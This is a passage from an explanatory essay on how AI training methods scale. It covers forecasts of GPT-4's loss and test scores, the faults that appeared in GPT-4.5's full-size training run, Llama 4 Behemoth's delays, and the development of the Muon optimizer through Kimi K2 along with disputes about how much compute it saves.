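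The LSTM is a more serious problem, because the whole result depends on how well one old design would have scaled. The team found little published work on scaling LSTMs, and tuning can matter a lot. The 2017 recipe recommended dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, but removing it cut the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Adding a second layer didn't help, as two-layer LSTMs did worse at every size and had a flatter curve. Still, researchers spent years finding good ways to scale Transformers, and nobody has put the same effort into the LSTMs of 2017.

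Newer recurrent networks suggest that such effort might have succeeded. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained a modernized LSTM at sizes from 80 million to 7 billion parameters, far larger than the models in the MIT experiment. It consistently reached a lower loss than Transformers for the same compute. This is consistent with the Transformer's steep advantage over the old LSTM, the design that laboratories actually replaced. But 352x is the gap between two particular designs, and without the Transformer, researchers might have closed much of it in some other way.

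Other features of the experiment probably favored the LSTM. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predicted tokens early in a passage as well as Transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. Their passages were 1,024 tokens long, and the MIT passages only 128, so the MIT test had fewer of the later tokens on which LSTMs do worse. Counting operations also doesn't account for the Transformer's ability to process a whole passage at once. An LSTM with GPT-3's budget might have taken far too long to train, whatever its loss per operation.

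The estimates for mixture-of-experts and data are the least certain because the team took them from other papers. Forethought argues that the gain from mixture-of-experts also grows with compute, and cites studies that put it at 7x at 10^22 FLOP and 20x at 10^20. These figures are inconsistent, since the larger gain is at the smaller scale, but each study found that the gain rises with compute. Using 7x instead of the assumed 2x would raise the total to about 12,000x and the share from scale-dependent methods to about 97 percent.

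Data could push that share the other way. Gundlach and colleagues judged that the published evidence supports a gain of at most about 3x from better data, and left it out of their total because it was too uncertain. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 essay by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, reports an experiment that suggests a much larger gain. They combined a typical public training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a typical public text dataset from each year, and trained models on up to 10^19 FLOP. Over the six years, better text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0x and better recipes gave 3.7x.

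All of the recipes were Transformers, so the experiment can't measure the effect of moving away from LSTMs. Patel and Han also measured scores on ten fairly easy tests instead of loss, and they think careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text too. If the 12x gain still held at 2023 scale and multiplied with the other gains, the combined share of the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction would fall from 88 percent to about two thirds.

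## GPT-4 and GPT-4.5: what small runs predicted and what they missed

The MIT team extended its curves across five orders of magnitude, and checking the result would require training an LSTM at 2023 scale. In 2022 OpenAI made a slightly shorter extrapolation that it could check. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company forecast GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth as much compute. The forecast was accurate, but it applied to a recipe that OpenAI had already chosen. The team behind GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, has since described how it chose a new recipe and what went wrong at full size.

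### Forecasting GPT-4's loss

A team can tune a small model by training it several times with different settings. GPT-4 was too large for that, so OpenAI set out to build software and training methods that would behave predictably as models grew.

To make the forecast, OpenAI trained a series of smaller models with the same methods as GPT-4 and recorded each one's final loss. It then fitted the curve

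L(C) = a·C^b + c

This is the scaling law from the first section with different letters, where c is the floor and b is negative. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss by substituting the model's compute for C. It made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any of the run's results. The actual final loss was very close to the curve, though OpenAI published this as a graph and gave no number for the error.

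OpenAI measured loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data. A model can get a low loss on text it was trained on by memorizing it, so testing the forecast on such text would show little about what the model had learned.

OpenAI kept GPT-4's training compute secret. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow estimates it at about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, partly from reports that the run took 25,000 chips for three months. On those figures, a model trained with a ten-thousandth of the compute needs about 5,400 chip-hours, or 225 chips for a day. That is somewhat more compute than GPT-2's whole training run used, but by 2022 a leading laboratory could do many runs of that size.

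### Forecasting test scores

Loss doesn't show what a model can do, so OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python functions. The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that work. OpenAI found that pass rates roughly followed

−(average of log(pass rate)) = α·C^(−k)

where the average runs over a group of problems, and α and k are positive constants. The left side is zero if the model always succeeds and grows as it fails more often.

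Suppose α = 0.3 and k = 0.15, and count GPT-4's compute as 1. For a model with a millionth of the compute, the left-hand value is 2.38, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 9 percent. At a thousandth, the value is 0.85 and the pass rate is 43 percent. At full size, the value is 0.30 and the pass rate is 74 percent. The pass rate can't keep rising in equal steps because it can't exceed 100 percent, but the left-hand value falls by the same factor with every thousandfold increase in compute, which makes it possible to extrapolate.

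The method fails when a small model never solves a problem, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its forecasts before GPT-4 finished training. The largest model used to make these forecasts was trained with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

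| Quantity | Largest test model, relative to GPT-4 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on internal code | 1/10,000 | Very close to forecast |
| Pass rate, third-easiest group | 1/1,000 | Very close to forecast |
| Pass rate, four other groups | 1/1,000 | Almost as close |
| Pass rate, easiest group | 1/1,000 | GPT-4 did worse than forecast |
| Pass rate, 15 hardest problems | n/a | No forecast |
| Hindsight Neglect | n/a | GPT-4 reversed the trend in smaller models |

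Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. It came from a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, so anyone extending the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but it did well.

The larger gap is in predicting abilities that small models lack altogether, because a scaling law for pass rates can be fitted only if small models succeed at least occasionally. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10 percent on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10 percent, but it reported no advance forecast of that result. In November 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that predicting the next model's new abilities before training it was "like a fun guessing game for us" (quoted in Thompson, 2024). *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of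 Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) still treated the problem as open and called for tests whose results scale more predictably.

### Why a new method is harder to forecast

Forecasting GPT-4's loss required only one curve, but to judge a new method, a laboratory must estimate the gap between two, one with the method and one without. That gap is usually tiny compared with the loss itself.

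On the invented curve from the first section, an error of 0.01 in the forecast loss at 10^26 FLOP is about half a percent, but it corresponds to about a 1.4x difference in compute. A method with a 1.2x compute gain, the kind Amodei says companies often find, would lower the loss by only about 0.006. A forecast this accurate could still leave the team unable to tell whether the method had helped.

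Direct comparisons are more accurate than this suggests, because some errors affect both curves equally and cancel out. If the test text is unusually easy, for instance, it is easy for both models. But a difference in how the two methods respond to scale doesn't cancel, and data on the old method can't reveal it. A laboratory has to train models with the new method at several sizes to discover a gain that depends on scale, however precisely it has measured the old curve.

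OpenAI also fitted its curve after settling on the methods. All the small models used the same methodology as GPT-4, so the fit came at the top of the scale-up ladder and did not replace any of the lower rungs. However, if GPT-4's loss had been well above the curve, the gap could have revealed a hidden fault of the kind Shazeer described.

The forecast may also have been easier because OpenAI had deliberately developed methods that behaved predictably at different sizes. Its success shows that a laboratory can develop predictable methods, but a new method that nobody has selected for predictability may be harder to forecast.

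### A year of rehearsals for GPT-4.5

In April 2025 Altman discussed the making of GPT-4.5 with three of the people who built it: Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of pretraining; Amin Tootoonchian, the chief system architect; and Daniel Selsam, who works on data efficiency. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, quotes long passages from the recording in *GPT 4.5*. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* covers more of the conversation, but software wrote these notes and garbled some words, including Tootoonchian's name.

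The project began about two years before the discussion, when OpenAI knew that a large new computing cluster was coming. The aim was a model ten times smarter than GPT-4. Altman's public statements from the time are consistent with a long preparation, although they were about "GPT-5" and this project's model came out under another name. In May 2023 he told the US Congress that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to in the next six months. In June he said the company was still working on the new ideas GPT-5 would need.

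Work on GPT-4.5 started about a year before its training run. Much of it went into de-risking runs, large rehearsals meant to expose problems before OpenAI committed its biggest cluster. According to *Behind GPT-4.5* (Hamamoto, 2026), an article written partly by AI for a consulting firm, the team started from GPT-4's configuration, which it knew to work, added new features one at a time and checked that each still helped as the models grew. Hugging Face used much the same approach for SmolLM3, at a far smaller scale.

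The runs had to be large because a fading gain is hard to spot early. For example, a feature's gain might be 1.5x at 10^22 FLOP and shrink by 10% with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10^23 FLOP the gain would be 1.35x, and the team could easily mistake the drop for noise. At 10^24 it would be about 1.2x, and the trend would be getting clearer. At 10^26 the feature would do slightly more harm than good. A team that stopped testing at 10^23 would probably have added it to the model.

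The GPT-4.5 team explained that if the test text resembles the training text, a change that only helps the model memorize will seem to make it smarter. A larger test run wouldn't expose the mistake, because the larger model would benefit from memorizing too. Two years after GPT-4's release, OpenAI's internal code was still the team's best test text.

The de-risking runs tested the training systems as well as new methods. Six to nine months before launch, the machine-learning and systems teams began working together much more closely than on earlier projects. According to Hamamoto, they devoted one large de-risking run to this joint design, adjusting details such as the dimensions of the model's matrix operations to suit the chips.

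### Faults that appeared at full size

OpenAI started the main run before it had fixed everything. The team said it almost always launches with many unresolved issues, because fixing them all first would delay the run unreasonably. Some issues can't be fixed in advance. New kinds of hardware, for example, fail often at first, and the failures become less frequent as engineers learn the causes.

A larger cluster loses more of its time to these failures. In ordinary large-scale training, the chips exchange results at every step, so a single broken chip can stop all the others. If each chip causes a stoppage once every 50,000 hours, or nearly six years, a run on 10,000 chips stops after about every five hours of computing, and a run on 100,000 chips after every half hour. If each stoppage wastes 20 minutes, the smaller run loses about 6 percent of its time and the larger one 40 percent, even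 though the two runs differ only in the number of chips.

GPT-4.5 also needed more chips than OpenAI had in any one cluster. Tootoonchian said the team had to spread training over several clusters and could not have used exactly the same software as for GPT-4. He said even the new system was "at the edge of what we could keep up with".

A team member recalled watching the run's estimated time to completion shift "from, let's say, two years to something tangible" as engineers resolved the main problems. The two-year figure was loose, but if Epoch AI is right that the run took 90 to 165 days, the early estimate was about four to eight times too long. The team attributed much of the improvement to fixing a few specific issues.

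One bug had been causing several faults that looked unrelated. When the team voted on the most likely cause, the correct answer got the fewest votes. The bug was in a function for adding up numbers in PyTorch, the public software library that OpenAI and many others build on. OpenAI ran mostly its own specialized code and used PyTorch's version only in unusual cases where speed didn't matter. With certain data, the function ran code that most users never reach, and Hamamoto reports that it then accessed the wrong part of memory. Such an error can cause different faults depending on what the program does next. When an engineer corrected the faulty line, all the outstanding faults disappeared.

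The crashes came only once every hundred or every thousand steps, so the team could easily have ignored them. They would have been even rarer in a small test. If a fault strikes chips at random and stops a 50,000-chip run once every 1,000 steps, it would occur about once every 100,000 steps in a 500-chip test. A test of 10,000 steps would then have a 90 percent chance of missing it. A scaling law can't predict this kind of problem, since the small runs used to fit it would probably have finished normally.

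Watching the run closely also brought false alarms. The team said that something that looked very bad turned out to be fine about half the time. Someone still had to investigate each alarm.

The team also improved the model's training during the run, and some changes helped more than expected. Mark Chen described this as normal in the interview *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen* (Kantrowitz, 2025). OpenAI often stops a large run, examines it, makes changes and restarts it, and did so with GPT-4 and its reasoning models too. Some discoveries can therefore be added after a run has begun, although the first section's estimate of the longest worthwhile run assumed that the recipe is fixed at the start. A new learning rate or a different mix of data is fairly easy to introduce partway, while a new network design usually means starting again.

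### A good forecast of a less useful model

Chen said GPT-4.5 performed as OpenAI had projected from its earlier models. But the team said one of its bigger surprises was how differently parts of its work had scaled. OpenAI has not named those parts.

Both accounts can be true, because errors in the predicted gains of individual methods can offset one another. Suppose the recipe has five new features, each expected to give a 1.3x gain, for a combined gain of about 3.7x. In the full run, two give only 1.1x, two give 1.5x and one gives 1.3x, for a combined gain of about 3.5x. On the invented curve, the final loss would differ from the forecast by less than 0.002, too little for anyone to notice, even though four of the five predictions about methods were wrong.

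It is also hard to tell how much the new methods contributed in total. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) credits more compute, more data and improvements in architecture and optimization. In the system card, which covers the model's abilities and safety tests, OpenAI (2025) wrote that GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4's "computational efficiency by more than 10x". That figure could reflect better methods alone, or compute and methods together.

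OpenAI's naming favors the second reading. The team said that each whole number in the GPT series stands for a hundredfold increase, so half a number stands for tenfold. Chen also cited compute and efficiency together when he explained the name. But tmychow estimates that pretraining compute alone rose about tenfold, in which case better methods would account for little of the increase under this convention. OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown that would settle the question.

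An outside check gives some support to Chen's claim. tmychow fitted a trend to the benchmark scores of eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months of one another and presumably trained with similar methods. GPT-4.5 scored at or above the trend's prediction for its estimated compute. The comparison is rough because it applies a trend from Meta's models to an OpenAI model. GPT-4.5 also benefited from newer post-training methods, which can raise benchmark scores without any change in pretraining.

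None of these forecasts covered how the model would compare with competing models two years later. On AIME, a mathematics competition, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, scored 87.3 percent. Human testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o in about 57 to 63 percent of comparisons, depending on the type of question, and the team said people liked it much more than expected. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-4.5 cost 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o, and that OpenAI deleted the words "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model" from its paper within hours. About six weeks after the release, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its service for developers.

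One drawback of a long development process is that rival methods keep improving in the meantime. GPT-4.5 may have delivered the full gain that OpenAI planned for in 2023, but by 2025 cheaper alternatives were available for many tasks.

The run also changed what OpenAI needed from new methods. Up to GPT-4, the main constraint was compute, but with GPT-4.5 it was the supply of some kinds of data. Selsam expects progress to come from many improvements in how much a model learns from the same text, "10% here, 20% there". At 15 percent each, about 16 or 17 such improvements would compound to a tenfold gain. That resembles Hanson's picture of many small innovations, and each would need its own tests.

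### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta's largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, is good evidence that a very large model can stall late in development, but weak evidence about the cause. *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Meta described Behemoth as having 288 billion active parameters (those it uses for any one token) and as a teacher for the company's other models. Meta never publicly committed to a release date, according to *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025). The account of the delays comes from unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report of May 2025, *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model*. According to Capital Brief's summary of that report, Meta's internal release target slipped from April to June, and then to autumn or later. Engineers had run into training problems and were struggling to improve the model enough to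 justify a release. SiliconANGLE's *Meta to postpone release of Llama 4 Behemoth model, report claims* (2025) adds that Meta reportedly worried the model would not live up to the company's earlier claims about its performance. "Training problems" could mean unreliable machinery, methods that stopped working at full size, or both.

### Where GPT-4.5's two years went

The team's account supports only a rough division of the time, because the dates come from remarks such as "basically two years ago or so".

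| Period | Testing methods | Hardware and engineering |
|---|---|---|
| About a year before training | Adding features to GPT-4's recipe and checking that their gains lasted | Preparing for the new cluster, training across several clusters, fitting the model to the chips |
| About a year from the start of training to release | Watching how features scaled, changing some of them during the run | Hardware failures, the summation bug, raising the speed of training |

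The second year also included post-training and safety tests. If GPT-4.5's training run took three to five and a half months and its release followed about seven months later, as GPT-4's did, the run and the period before release would account for nearly all of that year.

Testing methods before the run therefore took at most about half of the two years, and probably less, because the team also prepared the hardware and software during the first year. Most of the problems the team described from the run were engineering problems, perhaps partly because engineers can discuss a bug in public software more freely than a secret training method.

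OpenAI's other priorities may also have lengthened the project. Chen told Kantrowitz that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 was longer partly because the company had been focusing on reasoning models. But the GPT-4.5 team said the project took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort. Perhaps it needed that much effort only at certain times, such as the launch.

Much of the engineering delay came from being the first to train at a new scale. The team said its improved systems had made it much easier to train a model like GPT-4 again. A new method used in a second model of the same size should therefore reach users sooner than one that must wait for a larger cluster.

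How long a method in the larger model waits for release depends on when it passes its tests. A method that OpenAI accepted at the start of the GPT-4.5 project waited about two years, and one that it accepted just before training began waited about one. Faster testing might not have shortened either wait. If training could not start until the new cluster arrived, OpenAI could have used the time saved to fit more methods into GPT-4.5, but not to start the run earlier.

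## The Muon optimizer, from a small speed contest to a trillion-parameter model

The new methods in GPT-4.5 took one to two years to reach users. Muon, a rule for updating a model's parameters, went from its first success on a small model to use in a released model with a trillion parameters in less than ten months. Most of the steps are public, and so are the faults that appeared as the models grew. Researchers still disagree about how much compute Muon saves.

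### How Muon changes the parameters

After a model processes a batch of text, the training software calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change to each parameter would raise or lower the loss. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. The simplest rule moves each parameter a short distance against its gradient, scaled by the learning rate. Most optimizers also use momentum, a running total of recent gradients, so that one odd batch has little effect.

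AdamW, the usual optimizer for large language models, handles each parameter separately, dividing its momentum by a running measure of how large its gradients have been. A parameter whose gradient is steadily 0.001 therefore moves about as far at each step as one whose gradient is steadily 1. AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks parameters by a tiny fraction at each step.

Most of a model's parameters sit in matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Muon treats each matrix as a whole. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, give the rule as

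M_t = μ·M_(t−1) + G_t

O_t = NewtonSchulz(M_t)

W_t = W_(t−1) − η·O_t

G_t is the gradient of the matrix W at step t, M_t is the momentum, μ (usually 0.95) sets how slowly old gradients fade, and η is the learning rate. Without the middle line, the update would be ordinary gradient descent with momentum.

The middle line orthogonalizes the momentum matrix. Any matrix is a combination of independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Keller Jordan, who led the development of Muon, saw that a few directions usually dominate the updates to a Transformer. Orthogonalization makes all the strengths roughly equal, so the weak directions get about as large a change as the strong ones. Jordan guesses that some of the weak directions matter for learning.

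An exact calculation would be too slow. The Newton-Schulz method approximates it using only matrix multiplication, which AI chips do very fast. The software divides M by its overall size, so that no singular value exceeds 1, and then repeats this step five times:

X ← a·X + b·(XXᵀ)X + c·(XXᵀ)²X

with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. Each pass leaves the directions alone and changes every singular value s to as + bs³ + cs⁵. Suppose one direction starts at about 1 and another at 0.05. The weak one goes to 0.17, 0.57, 1.20, 0.94 and finally 0.76, while the strong one ends at 0.70. A 20-to-1 difference has almost disappeared. The result is only approximate, but Liu and colleagues found that ten passes gave a more accurate answer without giving a better model.

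Muon handles only the matrices inside the network. AdamW still updates the rest, including the parameters that represent the vocabulary.

### A 25-minute record

Muon came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The target matches Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. *modded nanogpt*, the contest's code and record table, lists a starting time of 45 minutes in May 2024. Jordan reached 31.4 minutes in June, mostly by tuning the learning rate and changing how the model encodes token order. Muon cut the time to 24.9 minutes on 4 October 2024, and an improved version reached 22.3 minutes a week later. Jordan has also given the date of the switch to Muon as 15 October and the gain as 1.35x, slightly more than the table implies.

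If the chips ran at 20 to 40 percent of their peak speed, the 24.9-minute run processed about 3 to 6 billion tokens and used 2 to 5 × 10^18 FLOP. That is about as much compute as was used to train the smaller translation Transformer of 2017.

Jordan thought the contest was better evidence than most optimizer papers, which often compare a new method with a badly tuned AdamW. Because each step takes slightly longer with Muon, anyone who could tune AdamW to learn as much per step could set a record by switching back to it. Seven people set the next 12 records, and all of them kept Muon.

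Jordan also used Muon to train a larger model with 1.5 billion parameters. It matched the largest GPT-2 on a standard test after 10 hours on eight chips, while AdamW took 13.3 hours. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports a gain of more than 30 percent in how much a model learns from each example. Jordan left open whether Muon would work for training runs with more than 20 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, and whether a large cluster could divide up the Newton-Schulz calculation.

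### What Moonshot had to add

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, answered part of this on 24 February 2025 in the paper by Liu and colleagues. It found that Muon's advantage shrank with larger models and more training text, and traced this to two faults.

The original version of Muon had no weight decay. Over a long run the parameters kept growing, and so did the outputs of the layers, until they were too large for the chips' 16-bit number format to represent precisely. Moonshot tested the remedy on a model with 800 million parameters and 100 billion tokens, about five times the usual amount of text for that size. Muon without weight decay learned fastest at first, but Muon with weight decay ended with a lower loss than either the original version or AdamW. The last line of the rule became

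W_t = W_(t−1) − η·(O_t + λ·W_(t−1))

where λ sets the strength of the decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, each step shrinks the parameters by 0.01 percent. The growth builds up over many steps, so a 25-minute contest run could easily end before it did any harm.

The other fault was that the size of the updates depended on the dimensions of the matrix. Orthogonalizing a matrix with A rows and B columns gives entries with a typical size of √(1/max(A, B)). That is 1/32 when the longer side is 1,024 and 1/128 when it is 16,384, so the same learning rate moves the larger matrix's parameters only a quarter as far. Large matrices learned too slowly, while small ones could change so fast that training became unstable.

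Moonshot multiplied each update by 0.2·√max(A, B), which gives every matrix a typical update of 0.2 times the learning rate, at the low end of AdamW's usual range of 0.2 to 0.4. In a test on a model with deliberately uneven matrix shapes, the loss was 2.789 when each matrix was adjusted for its shape and 2.812 with one adjustment for the whole model. The per-matrix adjustment also let Moonshot reuse the learning rate and weight decay it had already found for AdamW, without a new search at each model size. However, *Remark #1* (2026), a technical note on the adjustment, warns of problems when a team combines it with a recipe for scaling AdamW's settings, and generally prefers Jordan's version.

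Moonshot also had to write new software to run Muon across many chips. Because AdamW treats parameters separately, each chip can update its own slice of a matrix. Muon needs the whole matrix, so Moonshot's program collects the slices, orthogonalizes the result and discards the parts that belong to other chips. This increases communication between chips by at most a quarter. Moonshot noticed no slowdown, since the optimizer usually takes only 1 to 3 percent as long as the rest of a training step.

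With these changes, the team trained models of five sizes, from 399 million parameters on 8.9 billion tokens to 1.5 billion parameters on 38.9 billion tokens. Muon needed about 52 percent of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.9x. The team then trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. This run used 5.7 trillion tokens and about 10^23 FLOP, tens of thousands of times more compute than the contest run.

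Moonshot compared Moonlight with an otherwise identical model trained using AdamW, after 1.2 trillion tokens of training for each. Moonlight solved 37.2 percent of the HumanEval programming problems, and the AdamW model solved 29.3 percent. Moonlight was only 0.2 points ahead on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 2.1 points behind on a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

Muon helped much less with models pretrained with another optimizer. When Moonshot fine-tuned a public model with 7 billion parameters, Muon did slightly worse than Adam, AdamW's predecessor, on all four tests. To get the full gain, a laboratory has to use Muon from the start of pretraining, so the shorter route open to post-training methods is of little use.

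### Attention scores in Kimi K2

The next fault, overly large attention scores, had already appeared in Moonlight, though it did no harm there. Attention scores each pair of tokens by multiplying a "query" from one token by a "key" from the other, then converts the scores into weights that determine how much each token influences the result. Early in Moonlight's training, some scores rose above 100, which happened less with AdamW. Only about one score in 10,000 was that high, and the largest scores later fell.

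*Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes the development of Moonshot's next model. The team first used Muon on a test model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active. Its largest attention scores passed 1,000 within 15,000 steps. Attention weights grow exponentially with the scores, so a score just 10 higher than another gets about 22,000 times the weight. With scores in the hundreds, nearly all the weight can land on one token, and a slight change in the parameters can move it to a different one. The team says scores above 1,000 usually make the loss jump suddenly and occasionally ruin a run.

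Existing remedies didn't suit K2. One caps the attention scores after the model calculates them, but the queries and keys can keep growing. Another rescales the queries and keys themselves, but K2's memory-saving form of attention never stores the full keys when the finished model is running.

Moonshot addressed this with QK-Clip, which shrinks the parameters that produce the queries and keys. A Transformer has many attention heads, which calculate scores in parallel. After each training step, the software checks the largest score S in each head. If S is more than 100, it multiplies that head's query and key matrices by √(100/S). If S is 400, it halves both matrices, which lowers the score to 100. K2's form of attention requires a slightly more complicated version. QK-Clip adjusts each head separately because only a few heads have the problem. MuonClip is Moonshot's name for Muon combined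 with QK-Clip.

After smaller tests showed that clipping didn't worsen the loss, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Bai and colleagues report no sudden jumps in loss during the run. The largest scores stayed at the limit of 100 early on and settled below it after about 30 percent of the training steps.

| Step | Date | Parameters (active) | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | What Moonshot added |
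|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT record | October 2024 | 124 million | roughly 3–6 billion | 2–5 × 10^18 | n/a |
| Moonshot's scaling tests | by February 2025 | 399 million to 1.5 billion | 8.9–38.9 billion | 2 × 10^19 to 3.5 × 10^20 | weight decay, matched update sizes |
| Moonlight | February 2025 | 16 billion (3 billion) | 5.7 trillion | about 10^23 | software to divide the work among chips |
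| Test model for K2 | by July 2025 | 53 billion (9 billion) | not published | not published | QK-Clip, after scores passed 1,000 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion (32 billion) | 15.5 trillion | about 3 × 10^24 | n/a |

### A gain of 2x or 1.1x

Kimi K2 shows that Muon can train a very large model, but not how much compute Muon saved, because Moonshot hasn't reported results for the same model trained with AdamW. Estimates of the savings have to come from smaller models, and those estimates differ.

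Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives. They tuned each optimizer separately at six combinations of model size and amount of text, varying one setting at a time and keeping any change that clearly lowered the loss, until no change helped. They then retuned only the settings whose best values changed with scale, and fitted a formula to choose settings for models with 1.2 billion parameters. For AdamW, the formula's settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best found by a full search at that size.

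No optimizer beat the tuned AdamW by much more than 1.4x. The advantage of Muon and its closest relatives fell from about 1.4x at 130 million parameters to 1.1x at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, they also no longer improved average scores on other tests. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the standard 20 tokens per parameter.

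Model size alone can't explain the gap between this result and Moonshot's 1.9x, because the two sets of models overlap in size. Poor tuning of AdamW might explain part of it. Wen and colleagues showed that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe could make AdamW about twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters. Moonshot did search for good AdamW settings and used the same ones for Muon, which if anything should have favored AdamW. But its learning rate for a model with 545 million parameters was about 0.0009, while Wen and colleagues generally found that values of 0.004 to 0.008 worked best at 520 million. The models had different shapes and training text, so the difference in learning rates doesn't prove that Moonshot tuned AdamW badly, but it is a reason to doubt that the full 1.9x came from Muon. Comparisons between Muon and its variants have the same problem.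 In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) found that tuning both methods removed about 90 percent of one variant's advantage over ordinary Muon.

The two studies do agree that the gain shrinks with scale. Moonshot fitted a loss of 2.506·C^(−0.052) for Muon and 2.608·C^(−0.054) for AdamW, where C is training compute. The unit is probably petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10^19 FLOP each), since plain FLOP would give impossibly low losses. AdamW's loss starts higher but falls slightly faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal gives a compute-equivalent gain for Muon of about 2.1·C^(−0.037), which falls from 2.2x in Moonshot's smallest run to 2.0x in its largest. Extrapolating to K2, which used about 10,000 times more compute, gives 1.4x. That figure is very uncertain because the extrapolation is so long and the two exponents are nearly equal, but even Moonshot's own data don't suggest that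 K2 got the full 2x.

K2's training used about 480 tokens per active parameter, 24 times the standard amount, which may also have helped Muon. Wen and colleagues found that Muon's advantage over AdamW grew with the amount of text per parameter, at least up to eight times the standard. But at 16 times the standard, Soap, which also works on whole matrices, beat Muon, and in the smallest model a variant of AdamW did too.

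Batch size also matters. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, and a large cluster needs large batches to keep all its chips busy. Semenov and colleagues, who ranked Muon lower, ran their most carefully tuned tests with batches of up to 0.1 million tokens. Wen and colleagues used at least 0.4 million and think the difference in batch size explains much of the disagreement. K2 was trained with batches of 67 million tokens.

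*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports the best test of Muon at large scale. It compared Muon with AdamW on a model with 30 billion parameters (3 billion active) trained on 3 trillion tokens, and on one with 72 billion (8 billion active) trained on 1 trillion. Muon matched or beat AdamW at the ordinary batch size, and only Muon kept improving with larger batches. These runs used up to about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, more than eight times the compute at which Muon falls behind on Wen and colleagues' curve. However, they were mixture-of-experts models, while the curve came from models that use all their parameters for every token.

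Both results can therefore be right for the models tested. Muon was nearly twice as efficient as AdamW with Moonshot's settings, but only slightly better than a carefully tuned AdamW in Wen and colleagues' largest models. Muon probably saved some compute in K2, which was trained with huge batches on a large amount of text, but less than half. The size of the saving affects how much a laboratory loses by adopting Muon late. If the compute in frontier runs grows fivefold a year, a 2x gain is worth about five months of that growth, and a 1.1x gain about three weeks.

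Wen and colleagues also object that Moonshot judged models partway through training. Optimizers' rankings can change as the learning rate falls toward the end of a run, and Moonshot compared Moonlight with a matching model trained with AdamW about a fifth of the way through the planned training. The large gap in programming scores at that point may not have lasted.

### Who has adopted Muon since

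Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, used Muon to pretrain GLM-4.5 and its successor GLM-5, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). NVIDIA has added support for optimizers of this kind to Megatron Core, its software for training large models. PyTorch now includes Muon and lets users choose between Jordan's and Moonshot's methods of scaling the updates. A laboratory that wants to try Muon in 2026 no longer has to write the difficult parts itself.

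Muon has also become a standard baseline for newer methods. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), which proposed the variant that Xin later retested, uses Muon with a weight decay of 0.1 as its baseline to mirror frontier pretraining on a smaller scale. Muon can still need adjustments for new network designs. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* reports that a model combining attention with Mamba, a kind of recurrent layer, did better when AdamW optimized some of the Mamba parameters.

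Muon's known users are mostly companies that publish their models and methods. Leading closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic seldom say which optimizer they use, so Muon may be more common than is publicly known, or those laboratories may have something better.

### Why it took less than ten months

K2 was on a public leaderboard by 17 July 2025, nine and a half months after the first Muon record. Moonlight came out exactly halfway between those dates, 143 days from each. Moonshot must have chosen Muon for K2 well before July. If its chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed, pretraining took about 2 million chip-hours, or six weeks on 2,000 chips. On that many chips, pretraining would have had to start by early June, and probably earlier to leave time for post-training.

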